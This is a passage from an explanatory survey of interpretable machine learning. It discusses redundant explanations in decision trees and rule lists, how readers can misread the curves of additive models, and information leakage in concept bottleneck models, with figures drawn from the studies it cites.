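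In their measurements on rule lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev used a simple procedure that a person could carry out. It takes the conditions of the rule that fired and adds the first failed condition of each earlier rule. As they describe it, the procedure includes earlier rules that would have led to the same prediction. A careful reader could skip those rules, so the 50% figure may overstate the redundancy that would remain for such a reader.

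### What would have to change?

A refused applicant often wants to know what would have led to an approval. With a decision tree, the applicant can check each path that ends in approval and note which answers differ from their own. This may be tedious, but the work grows only in proportion to the tree's size. With a rule list, the applicant must find a set of facts that satisfies an approving rule without triggering any refusing rule before it, and a change that avoids one refusing rule may trigger another.

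Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that even deciding whether any change would reverse a rule list's prediction is NP-complete. A proposed change is easy to check, but no known method for finding one is fast on every list. The time these methods take can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The proof turns a logic problem called satisfiability into a rule list. The problem is to decide whether a set of requirements, such as "P or Q or not R", can all be true together. Each requirement becomes a rule that refuses any applicant who violates it. The rule for "P or Q or not R" refuses applicants who have R but neither P nor Q. An approving rule comes after all of these, so only applicants who meet every requirement can reach it. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether such a list could approve an applicant could therefore solve satisfiability quickly too.

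This is hard for rule lists and easy for trees, even though the two are closely related. Rudin and colleagues point out that every rule list is a tree that branches to one side, and that every tree can be rewritten as a list with one rule for each path. But one rule can combine several conditions, while an ordinary tree tests one feature at each step, so rewriting a rule list as an ordinary tree can make it much larger.

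The result matters less for the lists people actually use. If a bank's list has ever approved anyone, some change would get a refused applicant approved, since the applicant could in principle come to match the approved one. It is more useful to ask whether approval is possible while some facts, such as age, stay fixed, and in the worst case this is at least as hard as the original problem. But NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows as lists get longer, and a list with six yes-or-no features has only 64 possible cases, which a patient person could check. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also describe programs that find explanations for rule lists efficiently in practice. The theorem is a good reason not to expect people to answer such questions about long lists by eye, but it has little bearing on Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests.

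### How much redundancy matters

A redundant explanation is still correct, since the tree predicts a win whenever all five answers on the tic-tac-toe path hold. Marques-Silva accepts this but argues that redundant features can draw attention away from the ones that matter, as when a doctor focuses on a symptom that had no bearing on the diagnosis. They can also make an explanation too long to keep in mind. He adds that if redundancy were acceptable, listing every feature would be an equally acceptable explanation.

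That last argument goes too far. A path with four questions, one of them redundant, is much more useful than a list of all fifty features in a dataset, so a reader can tolerate the first without accepting the second. The two harms are plausible, but they are claims about people, and the evidence for them comes from logic and computation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write that most people would be unable to find the two decisive corners by inspecting the tree, but they did not test this on anyone.

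Their standard is also demanding. They call a model comprehensible if a person can find a sufficient and irreducible explanation without the help of a program. This is stricter than simulatability, since someone can follow the tic-tac-toe path to the right prediction and still not find the two corners that determine it. The appropriate standard depends on the task. Simulatability is enough for a clerk who has to apply a bank's policy consistently, but an applicant who wants to appeal needs to know which facts decided the case.

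Short explanations can leave out useful information. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees trained on data about mushrooms. One consists of a single question, whether the mushroom has no odour, and the other has an average path length of about six. The single-question tree reveals very little about how other features combine, and the paper considers the longer one more informative.

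A short explanation also holds only if its facts are right. If someone had misread the tic-tac-toe board and X did not hold the bottom right, the answers that had been redundant would matter. The full path would show that X holds neither the centre nor the top left, which is enough to predict no win. *ReasonX* (2026) raises a related objection about incomplete cases. If an applicant has not decided how much to borrow, different amounts may lead to different predictions, so there may be no single prediction for a sufficient set of facts to explain.

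Software can remove redundancy from an explanation. Izza and colleagues did this for the Interpretable AI trees in an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. The shortened explanation is exact, and Sokol and Vogt would call it endogenous. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev count this as a reason to keep using trees and rule lists, since exact explanations are much harder to compute for neural networks. But a user who relies on such a program is no longer reading the explanation directly from the model. The program also leaves the tree as large as before, since it shortens only the explanation of each case.

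### Building more compact trees

The simplest way to keep a tree small is to limit its depth. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* compares trees of depth at most four with trees that could grow to depth twenty. The deeper trees gave explanations well above the limit of nine items and did worse on both of the paper's measures of accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the deeper trees, because the researchers did not prune them to remove branches that add little. Still, it shows that a deeper tree is not always more accurate.

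A strict depth limit can also leave a tree too simple for its data. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) address this by letting a question have more than two answers. A question about age could have separate branches for people under 25, those from 25 to 60 and those over 60. With three branches at every question, a tree of depth four can have up to 3⁴ = 81 leaves instead of 16. Across 21 datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the single-tree methods they compared under the same depth limit.

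Park and colleagues' trees were larger, however, with more leaves than the others. They recommend the method for settings where people review one decision at a time, and they argue that no single measure of size can capture how interpretable a tree is. They limit only the number of steps on a path and do not claim that every step is necessary, so redundant questions can remain.

Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, reduce the number of questions instead. An ordinary tree has to test temperature twice to flag both very low and very high body temperatures. Upadhya and Cohen replace the fixed threshold at each question with a curve over one feature. Cases where the curve is at or below zero go one way and the rest go the other, so a single U-shaped curve can separate normal temperatures from both extremes. In an artificial example, an ordinary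 tree needed six questions and a depth of four, while theirs needed two questions. They also proved that for some patterns the difference in the number of questions can be arbitrarily large.

The new trees were also smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones on a range of real datasets. But measuring size by the number of questions slightly overstates how much easier they are to read. A reader can check at a glance whether a temperature is above 38 degrees, whereas each question in the new trees comes with a plot, and the reader has to find the right point on the curve before moving on.

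## What do the plots of an additive model tell a reader?

Additive models also use curves, but they add the curves up instead of branching on them. Researchers often call them generalised additive models, or GAMs. Their formula is

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here x₁ to x_D are the features of one case, E[y] is the model's estimate of the outcome, and b is a constant. Each shape function f gives one feature's contribution at each value that feature can take. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. If the model predicts a price, g usually changes nothing, so the contributions are in dollars. If it predicts a yes-or-no outcome, g usually turns the probability into log-odds, which are harder to read.

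### What the curves guarantee

Each shape function depends on one feature, so it can be plotted as a curve on a graph. Suppose that in a model of apartment prices, the curve for bathrooms is at −$60,000 for one bathroom and +$90,000 for two. The model then predicts exactly $150,000 more for any two-bathroom apartment than for an otherwise identical one-bathroom apartment, whatever their location or size, because all the other contributions are the same for both and cancel out.

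The same plot also shows exactly how much the feature contributes to a given prediction, which is the height of the curve. If the curve never falls, the prediction never falls as the feature increases. The height is partly a convention, because adding $10,000 to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Programs usually centre each curve so that its average contribution is zero. The −$60,000 therefore compares one-bathroom apartments with the average apartment, and does not mean that a bathroom lowers the price.

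*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes how a doctor might read the age curve in a model of death from pneumonia. The risk is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 67 and then quickly until 90. It also jumps at 67, soon after the usual retirement age, and at 85. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which uses additive models to study genetic sequences, recommends finding where a curve changes and checking how many training cases support each change. One of its models has ten features and no terms for pairs of features, so ten curves show the whole model.

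Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) write in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* that the shape functions "precisely describe the contribution of each individual feature variable", which is true by construction. They add that practitioners can therefore fully understand the prediction rule and learn more about the underlying data. Neither of these further claims follows from the formula, because the first is about what people understand and the second is about the world the data came from.

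### Adding up many curves

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, argue that people can easily simulate an additive model by reading each feature's contribution off its graph and adding the contributions together. This is plausible for a model with six features, the fewest in the ten datasets they study, but the datasets have as many as 57. An additive model may use every feature in every prediction, whereas a reader using a tree of depth four checks at most four conditions. With 57 features, a reader of the additive model would have to find a point on each of 57 curves and add up the values, some of them negative.

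Some curves are also harder to read than others. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that shape plots required, using 144 plots in all. The number of peaks and troughs in a plot accounted for 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. The researchers had recruited 83 people but excluded 26 who missed at least one of five questions about line graphs, so the remaining participants were better than most at reading graphs. The ratings measure how hard the plots felt to read, which may differ from how accurately people read them.

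Questions about several features at once take more work. Suppose a bank's model adds up scores for income, debts and age, and approves a loan when the total is zero or more. An applicant gets +2 for income. To find out whether the income alone guarantees approval, a reader needs the lowest points of the other two curves. If these are −1 and −0.5, the total can't fall below 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the income is sufficient in the sense that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use for trees. With 57 features, the reader would need the lowest points of 56 curves.

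Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied how hard such questions are for a computer. A program can quickly find the smallest sufficient set of features if each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, or if the curves are smooth splines, which are joined polynomial pieces. No known method is fast on every model when the features can take any value and the curves come from neural networks or collections of trees.

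It can be even harder to tell whether a feature ever changes a yes-or-no decision. A feature's curve may rise and fall without moving the total across zero, and checking whether it does can mean trying many combinations of the other features' values. Bassan and colleagues proved that this question is hard in general, even when every feature has only a few possible values. Like the result for rule lists, the proof concerns the worst case and matters little for a model with five features.

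### Pairs of features

A plain additive model cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In a standard example, bicycle rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A single curve for the hour of day has to average these two patterns. Many additive models therefore add terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which the reader sees as surfaces or coloured heatmaps over two features.

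The extra terms can greatly improve accuracy. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), they reduced the typical error on a bicycle dataset from about 100 rentals to 55. But they also spread the effect of the hour over one curve and seven surfaces. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowered the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in 90% of cases, and the exact figure depended on the other features, so no single plot could show it.

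The plots are also no longer unique, even for one fixed model. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that an effect can move between a curve and a surface without changing any prediction. For example, the curve for x₁ might rise steadily while the surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat. Moving the whole rise into the surface leaves a flat curve, and someone who looked only at that curve would think x₁ had no effect. Their remedy, called purification, leaves in the surface only what the curves cannot represent. When they applied it to models trained on several datasets, some of the purified plots contradicted the originals. Both full sets of plots describe the model exactly, but a curve on its own may not describe its feature's effect.

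Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in current models are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. He proposes a model in which every surface is a single hill or valley. In his *Titanic* survival example, three surfaces and a constant add up to −1.919 in log-odds for one passenger, or a survival probability of about 13%. On a bicycle dataset, a model with fifteen such surfaces had a typical error of 66 rentals, compared with about 100 for plain additive models and 49 for the best model with unrestricted surfaces. Simple surfaces can therefore keep much of the accuracy of unrestricted ones, at least when interactions are strong.

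### Conditional feature plots

*Interpretability-by-Design* proposes a different repair that uses curves instead of surfaces. Its conditionally additive local models (CALMs) give a feature several curves, each of which applies under a stated condition. The hour, for example, has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction and the day-off curve subtracts 122. The reader chooses the curve that applies and reads it as in a plain additive model.

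The hour's curve doesn't show the hour's full effect when the hour also determines which curve another feature uses. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for the hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving from 6 to 7 am therefore also changes the contribution of temperature. A dotted line marks this point on the plot, and an arrow shows the direction of the hidden jump, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals.

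In a test of the plots, 25 people, from novices to experts in machine learning, each answered two multiple-choice questions about the effect of the hour using the conditional plots and two using a curve with heatmaps. They answered 54% of the questions correctly with the conditional plots and 34% with the heatmaps. Most of the difference came from a question about how long the passing hours would take to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, which 40% answered correctly with the conditional plots and 12% with the heatmaps. Among the 13 participants who considered themselves advanced or expert, the overall scores were 65% and 31%.

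The result is encouraging but rests on few answers, and participants still got nearly half the answers wrong with the conditional plots. Everyone saw the conditional plots first, after a warm-up with a simpler example, and had no similar warm-up for the heatmaps. The study did not include the plots of a plain additive model, so it can't show whether conditional plots are as easy to read as ordinary curves.

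On 8 of 14 datasets with numerical outcomes, the new models had clearly larger errors than a standard model with surfaces. Allowing more conditions narrows the gap, but each further level can double the number of curves for a feature. The researchers judge that a reader can use two curves at a glance, but not eight.

### Why log-odds mislead

Most additive models for yes-or-no outcomes add up contributions in log-odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the same contribution changes the probability by different amounts for different people.

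*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob. A logistic regression, the simplest additive model of this type, gives Alice a risk of 0.10 and Bob a risk of 0.25. If a feature with a coefficient of 1.61 rises by one unit, each person's odds are multiplied by e^1.61, or about 5.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
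| Odds before | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after | 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.357 | 1.667 / 2.667 = 0.625 |
| Increase in risk | 0.257 | 0.375 |

If the model calls any risk of 0.5 or more "high", the same change makes Bob high-risk but not Alice. A third person who started at 0.99 would gain less than 0.01. A reader cannot see any of this from the number 1.61 or from a shape plot that rises by 1.61. The plot does show the correct direction, because with only two outcomes a higher total always means a higher probability.

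To test whether this matters in practice, Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase. They analysed the answers of 36 people who had completed the training examples and enough of the questions. Participants saw the coefficients of two-feature models, an input and its output, and then a changed input. They had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much.

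Each logistic model appeared beside a linearised version of itself, which adds contributions directly in probability. With the linearised models, participants did slightly better on questions about the direction of a change, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and much better on questions about its size, by 23 to 50 points. The most common answer about the size of a change in a logistic model was "don't know". Yet most participants found neither type easier to use, and only one preferred the logistic models. People can therefore read one model much better than another without noticing the difference.

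The survey made logistic models harder to read than they would be in ordinary use. Nobody told the participants what kind of models they were looking at, so even those who knew how to convert log-odds had to guess that they needed to. Without that information, experts misread bare coefficients, a realistic risk when a firm publishes its numbers without instructions. The study doesn't show that they would fail if they knew the rule and had a calculator. The models' effects were also straight lines rather than the curves of additive models, but data scientists have misread those curves too.

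The linearised model that Dervovic and colleagues propose needs no new training. It takes the total f(x) of the original model, in log-odds, and computes

risk = ½ + f(x) / 5.2

with any result below 0 set to 0 and any result above 1 set to 1. They proved that this is the closest approximation to the original, in squared error, that consists of three straight pieces. A coefficient of 1.61 becomes 1.61 / 5.2 = 0.31, so one more unit raises anyone's risk by 0.31, unless it reaches 1.

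This formula is easier to read because it is a different model, which starts Alice at about 0.08 instead of 0.10 and Bob at 0.29 instead of 0.25. In tests on public credit and bankruptcy data, it ranked people almost as well as the original model, reducing the standard measure of separation by at most 0.003 on average. But it turns risks below about 7% into 0 and risks above about 93% into 1, so a lender could not use it to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. On data from the lender Lending Club, the linearised versions of more flexible additive models gave about 80% of applicants a risk of exactly 0 or 1.

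### Curves that slope the wrong way

With three or more possible outcomes, even the direction of a curve can mislead a reader. The model has a separate set of curves for each outcome and adds up a total for each. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. An outcome's probability therefore depends on its total relative to the others, so the probability can fall even where the outcome's own curve rises.

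Suppose a model has one feature and three outcomes, A, B and C, and every total is 0 when the feature is low. When the feature is high, the totals are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B's curve rises from 0 to 1, but B's probability falls from 33% to 11% because A's total rises more. Subtracting 2 from all three totals at the high value would change no prediction, but B's curve would then fall from 0 to −1. Zhang and colleagues drew the curves of six models for a toy problem with three outcomes. The models make identical predictions, but depending on the model, the curves all rise, all fall, or do something more complicated.

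They also studied this problem in a model that predicts which of twelve outcomes a newborn baby will have: survival or one of eleven categories of causes of death. It has 85 features and so 1,020 curves. The model predicts a lower risk of death by accident for the smallest babies, and its predicted risk from congenital malformations is highest at about 1.5 kilograms. The usual plots obscure this because they show each cause of death relative to survival. In the plot for birth weight, all eleven curves fall as the weight rises to three kilograms, which suggests that a low weight increases every risk. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more between causes.

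Zhang and colleagues correct the plots by adding the same function to a feature's curves for every outcome. They proved that there is always a function that makes each curve rise or fall with the average predicted probability. The correction leaves all predictions unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, which makes it more attractive than the linearised model. But the curves follow only the average, so the predicted probability for one baby can still move in the opposite direction. The original plots were also correct, but they showed the odds of each cause of death relative to survival, which is not what the expert had taken them to mean.

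### When two features carry the same information

The difficulties so far concern how people read a given model. Another arises when the data do not determine the curves. Suppose a property dataset records floor area twice, once from the seller and once from a surveyor, and the two figures always agree. Three additive models could value each square foot as follows:

| | Seller's figure | Surveyor's figure | Sum |
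|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Model 2 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Model 3 | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

All three models make the same prediction for every apartment in the data, so testing them on those apartments would not reveal any difference. But their plots look completely different. A reader of model 3's plots would see the price fall steeply as the surveyor's figure rises.

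Each set of plots still describes its own model exactly. If the seller's figure were 750 square feet and the surveyor's 700, the two contributions would add up to $750,000 in model 1, $725,000 in model 2 and $850,000 in model 3, as the plots imply. A careful reader could see from the plots for model 3 that a small disagreement between the figures could distort the price. The plots would mislead only someone who took them as evidence about what makes apartments valuable.

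Features are rarely identical, but strong correlation has a similar effect. *The Quadrilateral Loss*, a 2026 paper on additivity in neural networks, gives the example of a housing dataset in which the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of the two curves well, but not the individual curves. Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It makes the individual curves unstable, much like the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu model.

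Siems and colleagues propose a partial remedy. During training, they penalise correlation between the contributions of different features, which discourages pairs of curves that largely cancel each other out. They tested this on artificial data in which only one of two features determined the outcome. When the features were identical, the penalty made the model rely on one of them, but the choice was arbitrary. When the correlation was 0.9, the model was more likely to pick the feature that mattered. Moderate penalties hardly affected accuracy. The penalty makes the plots simpler, but they can still feature the wrong variable.

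Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that a model's plots can fail to show which features affect the outcome directly. They generated data with seven features, three of which, X₁, X₅ and X₆, affect the outcome directly. X₅ is roughly the square of X₃. A model that used those three features had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced X₅ with X₃, the error was 0.539. The results varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so the second model was nearly as good. A scientist could not tell from its plots that X₅ affected the outcome directly and that X₃ did so only through other features.

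They also found that the penalty can remove the correlation between two contributions but leave them dependent in a more complicated way, so the separate effect of each feature stays unclear. They conclude that domain experts have to choose the features, because the additive model cannot.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

In real data, the curves also depend on the program that fits them. Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of training additive models on ten datasets. Four of them were almost equally accurate on average, scoring between 0.864 and 0.866 on the standard measure of separation, but their plots sometimes showed very different patterns in the same data.

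The clearest example uses records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, which is also the source of Rudin's arrest data. The curves from one tree-based program suggest that race has no effect on the risk of reoffending, while those from a program that fits smooth splines suggest a strong effect. In a third program's model, the length of a defendant's stay has no influence on risk, but in the spline model, risk rises steeply with longer stays. The three models scored 0.745, 0.743 and 0.742, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one set of curves, although Chang and colleagues warn that the spline model is overconfident about long stays, where it has few cases to learn from.

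They trace part of the disagreement to how many features each program uses. The tree-based program that found no effect of race adjusts whichever curve reduces the error most at each step. The curves for weaker features stay nearly flat, and stronger features that correlate with them take over their effects. A second version of the program works through all the features in turn, and its race curve shows a clear effect. A flat curve therefore means that race contributes nothing directly to this model's predictions, but it isn't evidence that the data are free of racial patterns.

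The sparser version's predictions were also worse for some small groups. On census data about income, its prediction error was 5% higher overall than the other version's, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "other". On the defendants' data, the error was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, but 2% lower for Native Americans. Those two groups had only 31 and 11 members, so the income data are better evidence. Still, the sparsity that Rudin recommends can hide a pattern a reader is looking for.

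The choice of program also affects the shape of the curves. In a model of deaths in intensive care, tree-based programs found sudden drops in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest a convincing reason, that doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Curves from such programs can also expose errors in medical data. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, the tree-based programs still produced an abrupt change at 225 and a drop at 175. So a plausible medical explanation is weak evidence that a jump is real. Smooth splines, by contrast, blur jumps that do exist.

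An additive model's plots describe the model correctly, but they often misdescribe the data. All three sets of curves for the defendants match their models exactly, yet at most one of their three contradictory accounts of race can be right about the data. Critics sometimes treat such contradictions as proof that additive models are not interpretable, but this confuses misdescribing the data with misdescribing the model. ProPublica's formula for COMPAS was worse, because it could be wrong about the model as well as the data.

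How much the second problem matters depends on the reader. The curves describe the bank's model, so they can show a refused applicant how it treated their income. But a scientist cannot learn from them whether income *causes* people to repay their loans. Zhang, Martinelli and John similarly argue that one stable set of curves may be enough for automating decisions, but not for understanding the data.

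One recommendation for scientists is to look at many good models instead of one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) defines this set, known as the Rashomon set, as all the additive models whose loss stays below a chosen limit. If race has a clear effect in every model in the set, the finding doesn't depend on which model the program returned. If the effect appears in only some of them, the data don't determine, within that limit, whether race has an effect. However, a reader who already had to study dozens of curves now has to compare them across many models.

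## Do concept bottleneck models decide from the concepts they name?

The readable part of a concept bottleneck model starts from concepts that a neural network has predicted, usually from an image, whereas an additive model starts from recorded facts, such as a defendant's age or an apartment's floor area. The readable part therefore explains a decision only if the reader knows what information those predictions contain. Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly found that the predictions can contain much more information than the concepts' names suggest.

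### Two stages and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). The first stage, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, into a list of concept predictions ĉ. The second stage, f, predicts the label ŷ, such as the bird's species, from that list, often with a weighted sum. The list is a bottleneck because the photograph can affect the predicted species only through it.

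Most concept predictions are probabilities, such as 0.9 for "black wings". A *soft* model passes these probabilities to the second stage, while a *hard* model converts them to yes or no first.

Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways, all of which need examples with known concepts as well as known labels:

- **Independent training** teaches the first stage to predict the true concepts and the second stage to predict the label from the true concepts. The second stage does not see the first stage's predictions until the model is in use.
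- **Sequential training** teaches the first stage in the same way, but then trains the second stage on the first stage's predictions.
- **Joint training** adjusts both stages at once to minimise label loss + λ × concept loss. The designer chooses λ, and a small value lets the model sacrifice accurate concepts for accurate labels.

All three kinds of model predicted labels about as accurately as ordinary neural networks, so the readable middle layer seemed to barely reduce accuracy. The layer also allowed interventions, in which a person corrects a predicted concept without retraining the model.

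### How a decimal can carry the label

Suppose a model has to tell sparrows from finches using a single concept, "has wings". The first stage gives 0.93 for every sparrow and 0.97 for every finch. Both values count as yes, so every concept prediction is correct. But the second stage can still identify every bird correctly by predicting a finch whenever the value is above 0.95.

Whether a bird has wings cannot explain this accuracy. Every bird has wings, so the true value is always 1, and a rule based on it would be right only half the time if the two species are equally common. The extra accuracy comes from the decimals, which encode the species although the value is labeled as having wings, an effect researchers call leakage.

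This model's first stage may have used finches' beaks to set the value for "has wings". But someone who reads the model will see that a higher value favours finches, and will probably conclude that the model recognises them by their wings.

An intervention can also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, even when the user supplies a true fact. If a birdwatcher checks a photograph of a sparrow and confirms that it has wings, the value for wings changes from 0.93 to 1. This is above 0.95, so the model changes its prediction from sparrow to finch.

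Decimals also have a legitimate use, which is to express uncertainty. If a photograph is blurred, a concept might get a value of 0.6, and the second stage should give that concept less weight. But the same decimal can also contain leaked information, and a reader cannot separate the two by looking at it.

### The experiments of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the knee x-rays and ten clinical concepts from Koh and colleagues' arthritis task, but gave each model only one concept. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade.

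| | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models with one concept made much smaller errors than the true value of that concept allows. The best of them was almost as accurate as the joint model with all ten concepts, so the bottleneck had hardly restricted it. Margeloiu and colleagues considered the errors from the other two kinds of training similar to those from the true concepts. However, the sequential models made slightly smaller errors than predictions from the true values for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that they leaked a little too.

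They also made saliency maps for models that identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg, even after independent training. Saliency maps are weak evidence, as Grote's examples showed, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may not suit these models. But the bird data give a reason to expect such results, because all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels. A network can therefore get the leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

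Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when nothing in training rewards it. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a model's first stage to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image. They then trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. Half the digits were odd, so the true concepts would allow 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

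The first stage was not trained to distinguish odd numbers from even ones. But its output for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary for being classified as a 4, so digits that look a little more like a 4 get slightly higher values. Together, the two concept values give rough information about each image's shape, which the second stage can use to separate many odd digits from even ones. Randomly chosen concepts with no meaning leaked information in the same way, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

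In a second experiment, each case had three independent numbers, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The model's concepts covered only the first two numbers. When exactly one of those is positive, which happens half the time, the label depends only on the third. On the standard measure of how well scores separate the two labels, the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, but a jointly trained model scored 0.999. It had encoded much of the third number in the decimals of its values for the two concepts. The second stage also gave the first concept more importance than it has in the true rule, so its weights would have misled a reader.

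### Measuring leakage

Researchers often define leakage through mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks about the label when

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

Here Ĉ is the model's prediction of the concept, C is its true value, and Y is the label. In the sparrow and finch example, C is always 1, so I(C;Y) is zero. The predicted value identifies the species exactly, so I(Ĉ;Y) is one bit, the information in one fair coin toss.

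The prediction for one concept can also leak information about another. This happens when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning that the prediction for the first concept contains more information about the second than the first concept's true value does. If the decimals of the "has wings" score encode beak colour, the weight on "has wings" partly reflects beak colour.

These quantities are hard to estimate when the predictions are continuous or consist of many numbers. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a simpler measure, which is how much a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy attainable from the true concepts. They tested models on images of clothing using eight broad concepts, such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The true concepts allowed an accuracy of at most 60%, but a standard concept bottleneck model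 reached 91%.

A surplus is strong evidence of leakage if the model has no other route from the image to the label, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against leakage. With all ten concepts, the jointly trained arthritis model made mistakes in predicting them, so it was less accurate than predictions made from the true concepts. It therefore had no surplus, although a model trained the same way with one concept had leaked heavily. A surplus is also impossible when the true concepts fully determine the label.

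*Measuring What Matters*, a benchmark by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), applies the information measures to four designs. The task is to tell two types of fictional robot apart by their body parts, but the concept list covers only some of the possible foot shapes. A higher score means more leakage.

| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
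| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, and the probabilistic model uses a probability distribution over such lists. Both can hold more extra information than the standard design, and both leaked about twice as much information about the label. The scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

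A low leakage score cannot show that a model decides from its concepts. The energy-based model scores near zero, but it predicts the label directly from the image until somebody corrects a concept. Its concepts contain little extra information because the prediction does not depend on them.

### Why accurate concepts do not make a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to the models' design. Training rewards a model when each named component contains enough information to recover its concept, but does not penalise the component for containing anything else. A component could even encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly, so high concept accuracy does not show that the model has a bottleneck.

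They argue that this also leaves interventions poorly defined. To correct a concept, somebody has to turn "yes" into a number that the second stage can use. Many models use unbounded scores, and the usual formula for converting a score into a probability reaches 1 only when the score is infinite. A common workaround, which Koh and colleagues introduced, uses the 95th percentile of the concept's observed scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". But if a score also depends on other features of the image, the concept's true value does not determine what the score should be, and overwriting the score changes the information about those features too.

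Skirzyński and colleagues measured the damage by "correcting" models with their own answers, converted to yes or no. The conversion changed none of the answers, so a model that relied only on them should have made the same predictions. The standard model passed this test when its concepts came from the true rule for classifying robots. In another test, a language model chose the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, supplied the labels. Accuracy on the corrected robots then fell by 7.8 points. The drop was the same when the corrections used the true concept values, so the model had relied on information that any intervention would erase.

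The same problem appeared on photographs of 25 bird species. A model trained on CLIP's labels identified 84.8% of the birds, but only 44.5% after the researchers set every concept to its true value. A model trained on human annotations rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. Before the corrections, the model with the less meaningful concepts was more than twice as accurate. The bird results come from one training run, but the contrast also appeared, though smaller, across several runs on images of skin lesions. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with clinicians' concepts and lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% with CLIP's.

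### A test with meaningless labels

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) tested whether the meaning of the concepts mattered. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a bicycle might get the labels for an apple. The concepts still appeared in realistic combinations, but they no longer described the images. Park then retrained several models to sort images into 100 categories. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should fall to chance accuracy, which is 1%.

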